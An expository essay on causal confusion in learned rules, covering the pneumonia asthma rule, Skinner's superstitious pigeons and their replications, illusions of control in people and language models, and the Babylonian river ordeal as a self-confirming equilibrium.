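# Superstitious behavior and causal confusion in learned policies

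## How a rule can predict well and have the causes wrong

Superstitious behavior is behavior that an animal or a person keeps up as if it caused an outcome that would have come anyway. The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave the phrase its technical use in the 1940s, when he applied it to pigeons. Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called causal confusion, or causal misidentification, in which a trained system relies on something that accompanies the right action or outcome but does not cause it. In both cases, the learner's policy, the learned or given rule by which it picks an action from what it observes, works well as long as the two keep occurring together. For example, a driving policy that brakes because its own car's brake light is on can appear to drive well for a long time. The error shows when the cue the policy relies on no longer accompanies the real cause.

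### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method the project tested produced readable if-then rules, including a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than the general population. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but the rule matched the records. Doctors had usually sent asthmatic pneumonia patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

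A logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of patient features, learned the same error. The researchers assumed that their neural networks, the most accurate models available, had learned it as well. They could have repaired the asthma error, but they decided against using the networks on patients because there might be other errors they had no way to look for. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a new, readable kind of model on 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably for similar reasons. The 46 features for each patient covered history, physical examination, laboratory tests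 and chest X-ray, but not the care that the patient went on to receive, so the effect of that care could only appear in the model as the effect of something else.

The explanation that intensive care lowered the death rate among patients with asthma is an expert judgement, and nobody randomized the care to test it. Caruana's 2017 abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, qualifies the explanation with "probably" and adds that people with asthma may watch their breathing more closely and reach a doctor sooner. If early arrival explains part of the low death rate, these patients would keep some of their advantage even if they were sent home. The rule is dangerous only if intensive care accounts for a good deal of the advantage, and the doctors thought that it did.

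Suppose that a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of them with asthma. All the asthma patients went to intensive care, and 50 (5%) died. The other 9,000 patients received ordinary hospital care, and 990 (11%) died. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5% death rate for asthma patients and 11% for everyone else. But 20% of asthma patients would die if they stayed at home, and the records contain no such patients.

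The hospital now uses the model to decide whom to admit. It admits a patient with features *x* if the predicted risk *f*(*x*) is above 8%, and otherwise sends the patient home. The patients sent home are exactly the 1,000 with asthma, and 200 of them die, compared with 50 before. The patients and their illness are the same as before, but the prediction is now wrong because the hospital acted on it and changed their care.

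Whether the model is good therefore depends on what it is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use. An insurer who forecasts claims without affecting treatment should use the 5% figure, but a doctor deciding on treatment needs a different number.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the two numbers. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of *y* among cases where one observes *x*, and *P*(*y* | do(*x*)) is the probability of *y* if one intervenes to set *x*. In the invented hospital, *P*(death | asthma) is 0.05, while *P*(death | asthma, do(home)) is 0.20.

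An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. A hospital that tosses a coin to decide who gets intensive care intervenes on care, because asthma no longer affects who gets it. A correlate is a feature that accompanies the true cause in the data but has no effect of its own on the outcome. Asthma fits this definition only in part, because it accompanied the care that saved the patients but also does harm, which the care hid. The model thus had the sign of asthma's effect wrong, which is worse than mistaking a neutral feature for a helpful one. A confounder is a third factor that influences two others and so makes them vary together. If able people both stay longer in school and earn more, then ability confounds the relation between schooling and earnings, and the two will vary together even if schooling does not raise earnings.

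In the invented hospital, a larger data set wouldn't show whether asthma or intensive care protects patients. A column for intensive care would match the asthma column row for row, so both theories yield the same rates, 5% and 11%. Their predictions differ for asthma patients at home and for other patients in intensive care, but even ten million records would include no such patients.

This problem can arise even when the overlap is imperfect. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, uses ability, education and earnings to show that two causal diagrams can fit the same distribution. In one diagram, ability affects both education and earnings, and education has no effect on earnings. In the other, education raises ability, and ability raises earnings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all people have high ability, and that 80% of them go to college, compared with 20% of the rest.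 Of people with high ability, 70% earn well, compared with 30% of the others. Then 62% of college graduates and 38% of non-graduates earn well. All such figures are the same under both diagrams, because the probability of ability times that of education given ability equals the probability of education times that of ability given education. But if everyone were sent to college, 50% of people would earn well under the first diagram, as before, and 62% under the second.

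It is normal for a rule to predict well and have the causes wrong. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions. The exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random would practically never be one. More observational data or computing power does not help, because the missing information is of a different kind.

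Outside knowledge of the causal structure can show whether a predictive rule has the causes right. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe the field as one that needs assumptions beyond those used to study association. In the pneumonia project, the doctors supplied these assumptions. They knew how asthma affects the lungs and how hospitals treat people who have it, and they could apply this knowledge because they could read the rule. The other way to find out was a trial, but Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomize patients' care to get a cleaner data set.

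### When use does not reveal the error

Acting on a prediction is itself an intervention, so it may soon expose the error, as it would in the asthma example. The next year's records would show a death rate of 20% where the model had predicted 5%, and the patients it ranked as safest would die most often. The hospital would discover the error only after it had caused 150 deaths.

But sometimes the action makes the prediction look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical case from cancer care. To cut back on palliative radiotherapy, a center decides to keep it for the patients with the longest expected survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the center stops treating them. However, fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation,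 so the center is now treating patients who gain little instead of those who would gain most.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before the change, when everyone is treated, 60% of patients with slow tumors and 40% of those with fast ones survive six months. Without radiation, survival drops to 20% for fast tumors and stays at 60% for slow ones. Such a model is often judged by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, where 0.5 is guessing. If the two groups are the same size, the AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 after the change. By that measure the model has improved, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumors die within six months.

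Checking the model's calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, does catch this. The model predicted 40% survival for fast tumors, and the center now sees 20%. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model stays calibrated before and after it starts to guide treatment, then either the treatments stayed the same or they changed only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. A helpful model therefore loses its calibration just as a harmful one does. They recommend a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers see the model's output and compares the patients' outcomes directly.

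### How strong the correcting signal is

A rule that mistakes a correlate for the true cause does worse than the right rule only when one occurs without the other. Let *e* be the intervention rate, the share of a learner's cases in which something sets the correlate independently of the true cause. Assume for simplicity that in each of these cases one does occur without the other, the wrong rule errs, and the error adds a loss of *L*. The wrong rule's average loss per case is then *e* × *L* higher than the right rule's. Beyond this difference, nothing in the learner's experience favors the right rule. When *e* is zero, the difference is zero, however large *L* is and however many cases the learner sees.

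Take *L* = 10, in whatever unit the learner's losses come:

| Intervention rate *e* | Cost of the wrong rule per case | Errors in 100,000 cases | Chance that 1,000 cases contain no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | below 0.01% |

The last column matters for learners that see few cases. If the correlation breaks once in ten thousand cases, a doctor who sees a thousand patients will probably never see an exception. A machine that trains on a hundred million cases will see about ten thousand, but it may still keep the wrong rule because the right one may have drawbacks. Suppose the right rule takes more memory or closer attention, which amounts to a loss of *c* per case. Then it does better only when *e* exceeds *c*/*L*. With *L* = 10 and *c* = 0.05, the correlation has to break in more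 than one case in 200.

The arithmetic also assumes that the learner receives *L* as feedback. If an asthma patient dies at home and the hospital never records the death, the model is trained as though *L* were zero for that patient.

### What it means for a network to believe something

In these cases, a pigeon or a neural network "believes" in a causal relation if it acts as if that relation held, whether or not it has opinions. Economists have made this sense of belief exact. In Schenone's definition, a decision maker treats education as a cause of earnings if its expectations about earnings differ between two policies that set education at different levels and hold every other variable except earnings fixed. The decision maker in that definition is a statistical model, so it doesn't need a mind. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, start from choices instead. If a decision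 maker's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, an observer can use them to recover a causal model, probabilities and values under which those choices maximize expected value.

Pigeons and neural networks may well violate the axioms, so it is safer to claim only that the learner acts as a believer would in the situations where someone has looked. On this reading, the pneumonia model alone has no belief about treatment, since it only outputs a risk. The model combined with the 8% threshold does have one, because together they send asthma patients home as if asthma would protect them there. The same model has no such belief when the insurer uses it. This reading also means that an observer has to watch the learner where correlate and cause are separated to find out which one it relies on.

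### The claim that reality corrects false beliefs

Many people expect errors of this kind to disappear as learners become more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an influential version of this claim about advanced AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022): "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." He argues that questions about the world have a single answer, or a narrow range of answers, so a system with a faulty way of forming beliefs makes bad predictions. These raise its training loss (the number that training tries to lower), and gradient descent, which adjusts the system step by step to reduce the loss, repairs the fault. He argues that nothing corrects goals in the same way, because a system can hold any of countless goals consistently and still do well on every case in training.

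Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gives a reason to expect the pull toward true beliefs to be general. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he describes good capabilities as "an attractor well". Systems trained in many different settings learn the same lessons about how to think accurately, and those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as countless facts about bags of apples rest on arithmetic. He sees no comparable pull toward the objectives a system's makers want it to have. Both men conclude that capabilities will generalize further than alignment, meaning that a system's skill will carry over to new situations but its good behavior will not.

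The asthma rule puts in question the half of the argument that concerns beliefs. Yudkowsky's sentence is about wrong predictions, and the rule made none on the hospital's records, so training had nothing to correct. He writes that misaligned goals can fit the loss function over one range of test cases and go wrong over a wider one, and the same is true of the asthma rule. Whether reality hits back against a false causal belief therefore depends on *e*.

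Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably reply that a general system trains in many settings, and a correlate that holds in one is likely to fail in another. For most beliefs, then, *e* will be well above zero, and there are theorems showing that an agent that adapts to enough changes must have learned the causes. A system that has read the medical literature could also reject the asthma rule on sight, as the doctors did. Both points seem right to a degree. But variety across settings raises *e* only for correlations that differ between them, and a correlation that holds throughout the training data is as unlikely to be corrected as the asthma rule was in that hospital. How often this happens is an empirical question. The relevant cases are those in which a learner had long experience, became good at its task, and either lost or kept a false belief.

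## Pigeons fed by a clock, and people who press on every trial

One way to study false causal beliefs is to reward a learner on a schedule that its actions can't change. Anything the learner then keeps doing to get the reward is superstitious. Skinner described the best-known experiment of this kind in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He kept pigeons hungry by reducing them to 75% of their well-fed weight, and put each bird in a cage for a few minutes a day. Whatever the bird did, a clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, and held it there for five seconds. AI training can create a similar situation when rewards don't depend on performance.

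### Accidental reinforcement

Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly on the number of repetitions. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side like pendulums, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. None of the birds had noticeably made these movements before the timed feedings began.

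Skinner attributed the rituals to reinforcement, the strengthening of a behavior by an event that follows it, such as the arrival of food. He held that reinforcement depends only on order and closeness in time, so food strengthens the behavior that came just before it, whether or not that behavior produced the food. If the hopper arrives while a bird happens to be turning left, the bird will turn left more often. This makes it more likely to be turning left when the hopper next arrives, which would strengthen the habit further. Each turn that isn't followed by food weakens the habit a little, a process psychologists call extinction. But if the hopper returns soon enough, the food strengthens the habit more than extinction weakens it.

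This also explains why the length of the interval matters. Skinner asks the reader to imagine a hundred photographs of the bird, each taken two seconds after the hopper withdraws. In nearly all of them, the bird would be near the hopper. Photographs taken after ten seconds would show it all over the cage, doing different things. So with a short interval, the bird is likely to be doing much the same thing at each feeding, and it has less time to repeat the behavior without being fed. Intervals of fifteen seconds worked very well, and intervals of a minute much less well. Once a ritual was in place, though, Skinner could lengthen the interval, and one bird kept performing its ritual at the same rate with two minutes between feedings.

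Skinner followed another bird for many hours while feeding it once a minute. A sharp turn of its head to the left grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner stood the bird on a drum that registered each hop, then stopped the feedings. The bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. Most of its hops had gone unrewarded even during the feedings, so for a long time it had little sign that anything had changed. When Skinner resumed the feedings, the hop returned, weakly after the first and more strongly after the second. He stopped the feedings until the hop died out again, then resumed them. This time the bird began walking around the cage, and the hop never came back.

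Skinner wrote that the bird behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its behavior and the food. He compared it to card players who have rituals for changing their luck and to a bowler who twists his arm after the ball has left his hand. In the previous section's terms, the loss *L* from this mistake is tiny. The food would have come as often if the bird had done nothing, so the ritual only wastes effort.

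### What the birds did just before the food

Skinner's explanation requires that the strengthened behavior came right before food, but his report does not give the timing of the birds' behavior. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, lists other omissions, including the number of sessions and how Skinner identified each response. The psychologists Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the study and recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings.

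Staddon and Simmelhag kept six pigeons at 80% of their normal weight. Four of them received grain regardless of what they did, every 12 seconds in one series of daily sessions and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in another. Each session had 64 feedings, and each series lasted between 26 and 111 sessions. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed a button for each of 16 kinds of behavior, which the two had defined from earlier sessions without food. The other two birds had to peck a lit key to get grain, and two of the first four later had to as well.

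Every bird came to behave differently early and late in the interval between feedings. Soon after eating, a bird might turn in quarter circles, flap its wings, peck at the floor or sidestep along the wall that held the hopper. These behaviors, which Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities, varied a good deal from bird to bird and rarely occurred just before the next feeding. Later in the interval, a single behavior, the terminal response, took over and lasted until the food came. It began six to eight seconds after the last feeding on the 12-second schedule and after about two seconds on the irregular one. When food came regardless of behavior, the terminal response was almost always pecking at the wall around the hopper. Bird 29 instead put its head into the hopper opening on the irregular schedule, but it switched to pecking when it moved to the 12-second one.

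The behavior right before food differed least between birds. If the rituals had arisen by accident, it should have differed most, because each bird had its own accidents. Making the food depend on a peck also changed the overall pattern very little.

Bird 49's behavior is even harder to reconcile with Skinner's account. Steele describes how, during its first seven sessions on the 12-second schedule, the bird spent more than 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the hopper opening. Those sessions included 448 feedings, so food followed this behavior about 400 times. The bird then abruptly switched to pecking at the wall and continued to do so for the next 29 sessions. In 2020 Staddon stressed that the bird had never pecked right before food until the switch, so accidental reinforcement cannot have produced the pecking.

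Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that regular feeding works like Pavlov's conditioning, in which a signal that comes before food begins to trigger behavior connected with eating. Here the signal is the time since the last meal. Other laboratories had found that pigeons will start to peck a key that lights up a few seconds before food, even when pecking isn't required. Williams and Williams reported in 1969 that pigeons go on pecking even when each peck turns off the light and cancels the food. A bird that pecked only because pecking had produced food would stop. Staddon and Simmelhag kept a role for reinforcement but compared it to natural selection, because it selects among behaviors that the animal's hunger, history and surroundings have already produced.

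### Rewarding and withholding reward from the ritual

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas reported nine experiments on the same question. Most used about four pigeons, and food usually came every 15 seconds. The birds in the first experiment didn't peck. After eating, they often circled away and then returned to the wall that held the hopper, where they bobbed their heads, swung their necks, stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched it with their feet. This behavior appeared within the first two sessions. It included several of Skinner's rituals, such as the pendulum swing, but all of the birds showed most of the movements.

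Timberlake and Lucas then tested how much this behavior depended on reward. They trained two new birds to peck the wall for food and two to turn in circles, so that these behaviors would be frequent, and often close in time to food, when free feeding began. Both behaviors were frequent at first but then gave way to the usual activity at the wall. The observer who coded the behavior did not know which bird had learned what. In another experiment, they stopped feeding four birds for 12 sessions, until the birds stood nearly motionless, and then resumed. These birds went back to the wall, whereas Skinner's hopping bird had eventually developed a new ritual.

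Next, Timberlake and Lucas made the food depend on the wall behavior, delivering it as soon as a bird had spent three seconds within 8 centimeters of the hopper. Three of the four birds then spent slightly less of their time at the wall, because they still walked away after each meal and the meals now came faster. When the researchers held the number of feedings constant, they found no consistent change. If accidental rewards had been maintaining the behavior, dependable ones should have strengthened it considerably.

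They also tried the opposite, withholding food from four naive birds whenever a bird was near the hopper, except in the first three seconds after a meal. All four developed the wall behavior anyway. One kept stepping and bobbing at the wall. Another soon switched to standing still some distance from the hopper, and two gradually shifted to circling and to bobbing toward the middle of the chamber. Pigeons fed regardless of their behavior had already shown all of these replacement behaviors.

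Timberlake and Lucas concluded that Skinner's explanation is wrong, and that regular food draws out food-seeking patterns the species already has. In their last experiment, they moved the hopper to the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds then walked around it with their heads toward the ground, as pigeons do when they search for scattered grain. Their account also corrects Staddon and Simmelhag, who had made pecking central. Timberlake and Lucas got pecking from only a few birds, after changing the strain of pigeon or running as many as 50 sessions.

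The results leave some room for reward. Three of the four birds that lost food at the wall spent less time there, and birds trained to turn continued to move around more than the others. Timberlake and Lucas concede that they cannot strictly rule out that accidental rewards maintain a pattern once food has elicited it. But then the birds should have started out alike and drifted apart, whereas Timberlake and Lucas had the impression that they became more alike. Most of the birds were also older females of one strain in a large chamber, which may have made the behavior look more uniform than it did in Skinner's cages. Timberlake and Lucas suspect that Skinner watched mostly early in training, when behavior may vary more.

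Skinner stood by his explanation. In an extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 11*, he names Staddon and Simmelhag and suggests that people may have challenged the effect because it is such good evidence for the power of operant conditioning, or learning from the consequences of one's own behavior. In another extract from the Foundation, he says he is "quite sure" of his original observation, which he had repeated many times, often in lectures. He says that a hungry pigeon fed every twenty seconds soon shows "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography" (form of movement).

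But his critics disputed that accident determines the form of the rituals, not that the rituals occur. A lecture demonstration cannot settle that dispute unless someone records what each bird does right before the food arrives. His explanation remained popular anyway. *Predictable Peckers*, a letter to the Association for Psychological Science's magazine, *APS Observer*, objects to a 2008 article that had repeated it.

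### Whether the pigeon mistook a cause

If Skinner was right, the pigeon wrongly credits the food to whatever came just before it, which is a simple form of causal confusion. If Timberlake and Lucas were right, the pigeon has correctly learned that food comes here at regular times, and it does what pigeons do when food is near. Its bobbing is then more like a dog's salivation at the sound of a bell, and does not imply that the pigeon treats bobbing as the cause of the food.

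By the standard of the previous section, we can tell which of these is the case only by separating the action from the outcome. A bird that bobs at the wall to get food should stop when bobbing makes it lose the food. One of the four birds didn't stop, and the others changed their behavior over days. This favors the view that most of the pigeons' dance never involved a belief about causes, though consequences could still modify it. The evidence for Skinner's process is better when pigeons have first pecked a key for food. Several researchers have found that about three rewards for pecking are enough to keep a pigeon pecking after the food no longer depends on it. Timberlake and Lucas reply that pecking a lit key is close to natural feeding, so food delivered at regular intervals can keep prompting it without any accidental reward.

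In 1978, Peter Killeen tested whether pigeons can tell the effects of their own actions from other events. A pigeon pecked at a lit key in the center of a panel. Sometimes a peck turned off the light, and sometimes the light went off by itself. Two side keys then lit up, and the bird received food for choosing the right-hand key if its peck had turned off the light and the left-hand key if it had not. The birds were correct on 80% to 90% of trials. They reported causing the change more often when their last peck had come just before it. They also favored whichever answer brought more food, and Killeen therefore argued that superstition comes from bias, not from an inability to detect causes.

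In a 2023 replication, *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe also tested other kinds of event. Six pigeons pecked a blue key for an average of 30 seconds per trial. Then the key went dark, the bird got three seconds of food, or the whole chamber went dark for three seconds. A peck had produced the event on half of the trials. The birds were good at telling whether they had caused the event when the key went dark, worse after blackouts, and close to chance after food. Extra training, in which only the correct side key lit up, did not significantly improve their accuracy.

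This weakens Killeen's conclusion, because Skinner's birds were also fed, and pigeons seem to be worst at identifying the cause of food. This may be partly because the task requires memory. A bird that has to turn away to eat may forget what it did, or may no longer be facing the key it was about to choose. But Gomes-Ng and colleagues found no general tendency for pigeons to answer that they had caused the event. Their birds preferred the right-hand key, whichever answer it stood for. Something besides uncertainty must therefore lead a pigeon to act as though it caused a meal.

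### When it pays to act on false associations

Natural selection could produce such a tendency, and the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko worked out in 2009 when it would. Let *p* be the probability that two events are really connected, *b* what the animal gains by responding if they are, and *c* what it loses by responding. In the simplest case, selection favors responding whenever *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. If *b* is large enough, this holds even when *p* is small, and the animal will then be wrong most of the times it responds.

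Suppose a bird hears a rustle in the grass. It loses one unit of feeding if it flies away, and 100 units if it stays and the rustle was a predator. If two rustles in a hundred are predators, a bird that always flees loses 100 units per hundred rustles, while a bird that always stays loses 200. Always fleeing is therefore the right policy for what the bird can hear, although 98 of its 100 flights are unnecessary and an observer who saw only those would call it superstitious.

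Foster and Kokko add that animals cannot always tell events apart. If the bird cannot distinguish rustles that predators sometimes make from rustles that only the wind makes, the best available policy may be to flee from both. It then treats the wind's rustles as a sign of predators, which they never are. This is much like the previous section's trade-off between the errors a wrong rule causes and what the right one requires.

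The argument shows that accepting false alarms can be beneficial overall, but not that any particular ritual evolved for that reason. Gomes-Ng and colleagues also consider their results somewhat at odds with a general readiness to see one's own behavior as a cause. The pigeons' circling is easier to explain. Timberlake and Lucas point out that pigeons outside the laboratory often feed briefly in one place, then move on and keep searching, which makes sense when seeds lie in patches. The caged birds keep this habit even though their searching finds nothing.

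### Measuring control

People can say what they believe about causes, and psychologists can compare their answer with a number. The usual one is the contingency between an action and an outcome:

Δ*P* = *P*(outcome | action) − *P*(outcome | no action)

Δ*P* runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means the outcome is more frequent with the action than without it, and zero means it is equally frequent either way. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pill. If 40 of 100 patients who take it recover, and so do 40 of 100 who do not, Δ*P* is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.

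The contingency is calculated from observations, so it can be misleading about causes, as the asthma rule was. In a laboratory task, the experimenter can fix the chance of the outcome in advance, whatever the participant does, so Δ*P* over many trials measures the effect of the action.

People can be fairly good at judging whether their actions cause an outcome. Gomes-Ng and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which college students tapped a telegraph key and rated how far their taps caused an outcome, such as a gain of points. The ratings roughly matched the probability that a tap produced the outcome. But people also show an illusion of control, the belief that they influence an outcome that is independent of what they do.

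Helena Matute found in 1996 that the illusion depends on what people are trying to do. People who wanted to obtain an outcome acted at nearly every opportunity and wrongly concluded that they controlled it. People told to find out how much control they had also chose not to act on many trials, and they were much better at noticing that they had none. Someone who always acts learns how often the outcome occurs with the action but not how often it occurs without it. The hospital with no asthma patients at home had the same gap in its records.

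### Five trials without the action

Imagine that a person can press a button on each of 100 trials. A light comes on in 75% of the trials, whatever the person does, so the true contingency is zero. The person wants the light and presses on 95 trials. It comes on in about 71 of them, which is 75%. Everything the person knows about not pressing comes from the other five trials, and five trials can easily be misleading:

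| Trials with light, out of the five without a press | Chance of this | Contingency the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1.6% | 0.55 or more |
| 2 | 8.8% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 26.4% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 39.6% | −0.05 |
| 5 | 23.7% | −0.25 |

The light has about a 10% chance of coming on in two or fewer of the five trials without a press. The person then sees it come on in 75% of trials with a press and at most 40% of trials without one, which looks like strong control. If the person had pressed on only 50 trials, the chance of seeing 40% or less in the other 50 would be below one in a million.

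However, the chance errors in the table average out to zero, and in 63% of cases the button looks useless or slightly harmful. Having few trials without the action therefore makes the evidence unreliable but does not by itself favor a belief in control. The person's later behavior can favor it. Someone who thinks that pressing works will go on pressing and see few of the trials without a press that could correct the belief, whereas someone who thinks that pressing does harm will hold off and soon learn that it made no difference.

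Another possible reason is that people pay too much attention to coincidences. The person in the example has seen the light follow a press about 71 times. Someone who feels better after taking a pill often reasons this way, and does not ask how many people feel better without it.

In 2011, Fernando Blanco, Matute and Miguel Vadillo compared these possibilities by letting participants try as often as they liked to influence an outcome they could not control. Those who acted more often judged their control to be greater, as Matute's earlier result would suggest. But participants' frequency of action predicted their judgments better than the contingency they happened to experience, and the bias did not disappear with more trials. This suggests that unlucky samples are only part of the problem, and that frequent action can strengthen the belief in control even when the few trials without action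 are representative.

Pressing on every trial can be reasonable for someone who wants the light. Suppose the button did work, and the light came on in 95% of trials with a press and 75% without. Someone who held off on 50 of 100 trials to find this out would get about 10 fewer lights. If pressing takes almost no effort, pressing every time is the best way to get the light, although it is a very poor way to learn what causes it. The participants who only had to judge the button did not want the light, so they could hold off without losing anything they wanted.

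How researchers measure the illusion also matters. According to Carro and colleagues, participants typically see 20 to 100 trials and then rate the cause from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). When the true contingency is zero, researchers count any rating above 0 as some degree of illusion, but participants can only err upward on this scale. Suppose a person in the example reported the contingency in the table as a percentage and answered 0 whenever the button seemed useless or harmful. Over many repetitions, this person's ratings would average about 8, without any bias in reasoning. Small positive averages are therefore weak evidence of an illusion. Comparisons between groups, such as people who act often and people who act less often, are more informative.

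### The same test for language models

Carro and colleagues gave the pill task to three language models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini, Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a treatment had no effect. Each scenario listed between 20 and 100 patients and showed whether each had received the treatment and whether each had recovered. The prompt asked the model to answer as a doctor who works on a rare disease, or as a university researcher when the treatment came from alternative medicine. The model then rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100, with 50 meaning "quite effective". They collected ten answers per scenario at a setting that makes the answers vary.

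The correct rating was always 0, but the average was 75.7 for GPT-4o-Mini, 40.5 for Claude-3.5-Sonnet and 33.1 for Gemini-1.5-Pro. GPT-4o-Mini never gave a 0, while Claude did in 4.6% of its ratings and Gemini in 20.5%. Some treatments were real drugs, such as paracetamol, but prior knowledge of them does not explain the high ratings, because treatments with invented names, such as "Glimber medicine", were rated no lower and, if anything, slightly higher.

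The explanation for people who press too often cannot apply here either, because the models did not choose who got the treatment and the list in the prompt included untreated patients. The error must have occurred between reading the list and giving the rating. Adding more untreated patients would not obviously help a model that did not use the ones already listed.

The results give weaker support than Carro and colleagues claim for the view that language models reproduce causal language without understanding causes. They tested only treatments with no effect, so we cannot tell from the data whether the ratings would rise for a treatment that works. A model that tends to avoid the ends of a scale would also score badly on this test, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not run human participants for comparison or ask the models to reason step by step before answering, although the task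 needs only four counts, two divisions and a subtraction. Newer models that reason this way before answering might well do better. Carro and colleagues suggest testing step-by-step prompts, and also scenarios in which the treatment helps or harms, which would show whether the ratings depend on the contingency at all.

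## The river ordeal in the Code of Hammurabi

Someone who presses a button on every trial can find out whether it does anything by not pressing it a few times, but some false beliefs are harder to test because the occasion rarely comes up. The second law in the Code of Hammurabi, a collection of Babylonian laws from the 18th century BC, seems to rest on one such belief, that the river would drown the guilty and spare the innocent. Under this law, a man accused of a crime leaped into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he escaped unhurt, the law treated him as innocent, the accuser was put to death, and the accused took the accuser's house.

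This procedure can identify criminals only if guilty people are more likely to drown than innocent ones. In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2006), the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine ask why Hammurabi needed such an elaborate procedure if people would believe that. He could have announced that lightning strikes criminals dead, which would deter crime just as well if people believed it, without witnesses or judges. They answer that people would soon learn that lightning doesn't single out criminals, but might never learn that guilt doesn't affect who drowns.

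### A game with a river and a game with lightning

Fudenberg and Levine compare two simplified games. In the river game, a suspect decides whether to commit a crime. If he doesn't, the game ends and both he and the accuser get 0. If he does, the accuser must name either the criminal or an innocent third person, who then goes into the river. Anyone in the river drowns with probability *p*, guilty or not. If the person survives, the accuser pays a penalty *P*, and a criminal who drowns also loses *P*. The crime is worth *B*₁ to the suspect. A false accusation is worth *B*₂ to the accuser, who may want an enemy dead.

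Accusers believe that the river always spares the innocent, so they are certain they will be punished if they lie. This belief prevents crime if *p* × *P* is greater than both *B*₁ and *B*₂. The risk of drowning then deters suspects as long as accusers are honest, and accusers who hold the belief prefer to be honest.

The only player in the lightning game is a suspect. Lightning strikes him with a small probability *q* whether or not he commits a crime, but he believes it strikes every criminal.

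Suppose that *P* is 10, *B*₁ is 3, *B*₂ is 2, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.01. The average payoffs are then:

| Choice | What the believer expects | What he would really get |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning game: suspect commits a crime | −7 | 2.9 |
| Lightning game: suspect commits no crime | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| River game: accuser names the criminal | −5 | −5 |
| River game: accuser names an innocent person | −8 | −3 |

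The suspect would do better to commit the crime, and the accuser would do better to lie. If accusers did lie, suspects in the river game would gain 3 from every crime, so deterrence depends on what accusers believe. An accuser might also prefer to stay silent, since he loses 5 on average even when he tells the truth. Fudenberg and Levine note that this option doesn't change the result if he loses enough from seeing the criminal go free.

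They also consider a version without the river, in which the accuser's word is enough to condemn someone and he never risks punishment. He then knows he would gain *B*₂ by lying, so he lies, and crime becomes worthwhile. The river keeps accusers honest because it makes the result of a lie depend on chance, and they are wrong about the odds.

### One step and two steps off the path of play

The path of play is what happens when everyone does what they normally do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each person makes the best choice given his beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything he sees on the path of play, but they can be wrong about things that never happen. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* explains this by distinguishing passive from active learning. People passively learn the consequences of what they do, but they have to experiment to learn the consequences of what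 they don't do. A program that trains only against itself has the same difficulty with moves it never plays.

A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, also requires each person's choice to be the best one given what would really happen if he alone acted differently. The lightning belief does not meet this requirement, because a suspect would gain by committing a crime.

A situation is one step off the path if a single unusual act leads to it. When nobody commits crimes in the lightning game, a crime is one step off the path, and any suspect can take that step and see whether lightning follows. In the river game, a crime is also one step off the path, but a false accusation is two steps off, because somebody must first commit a crime. The accuser is mistaken about what happens after both steps, and he cannot take the first one himself.

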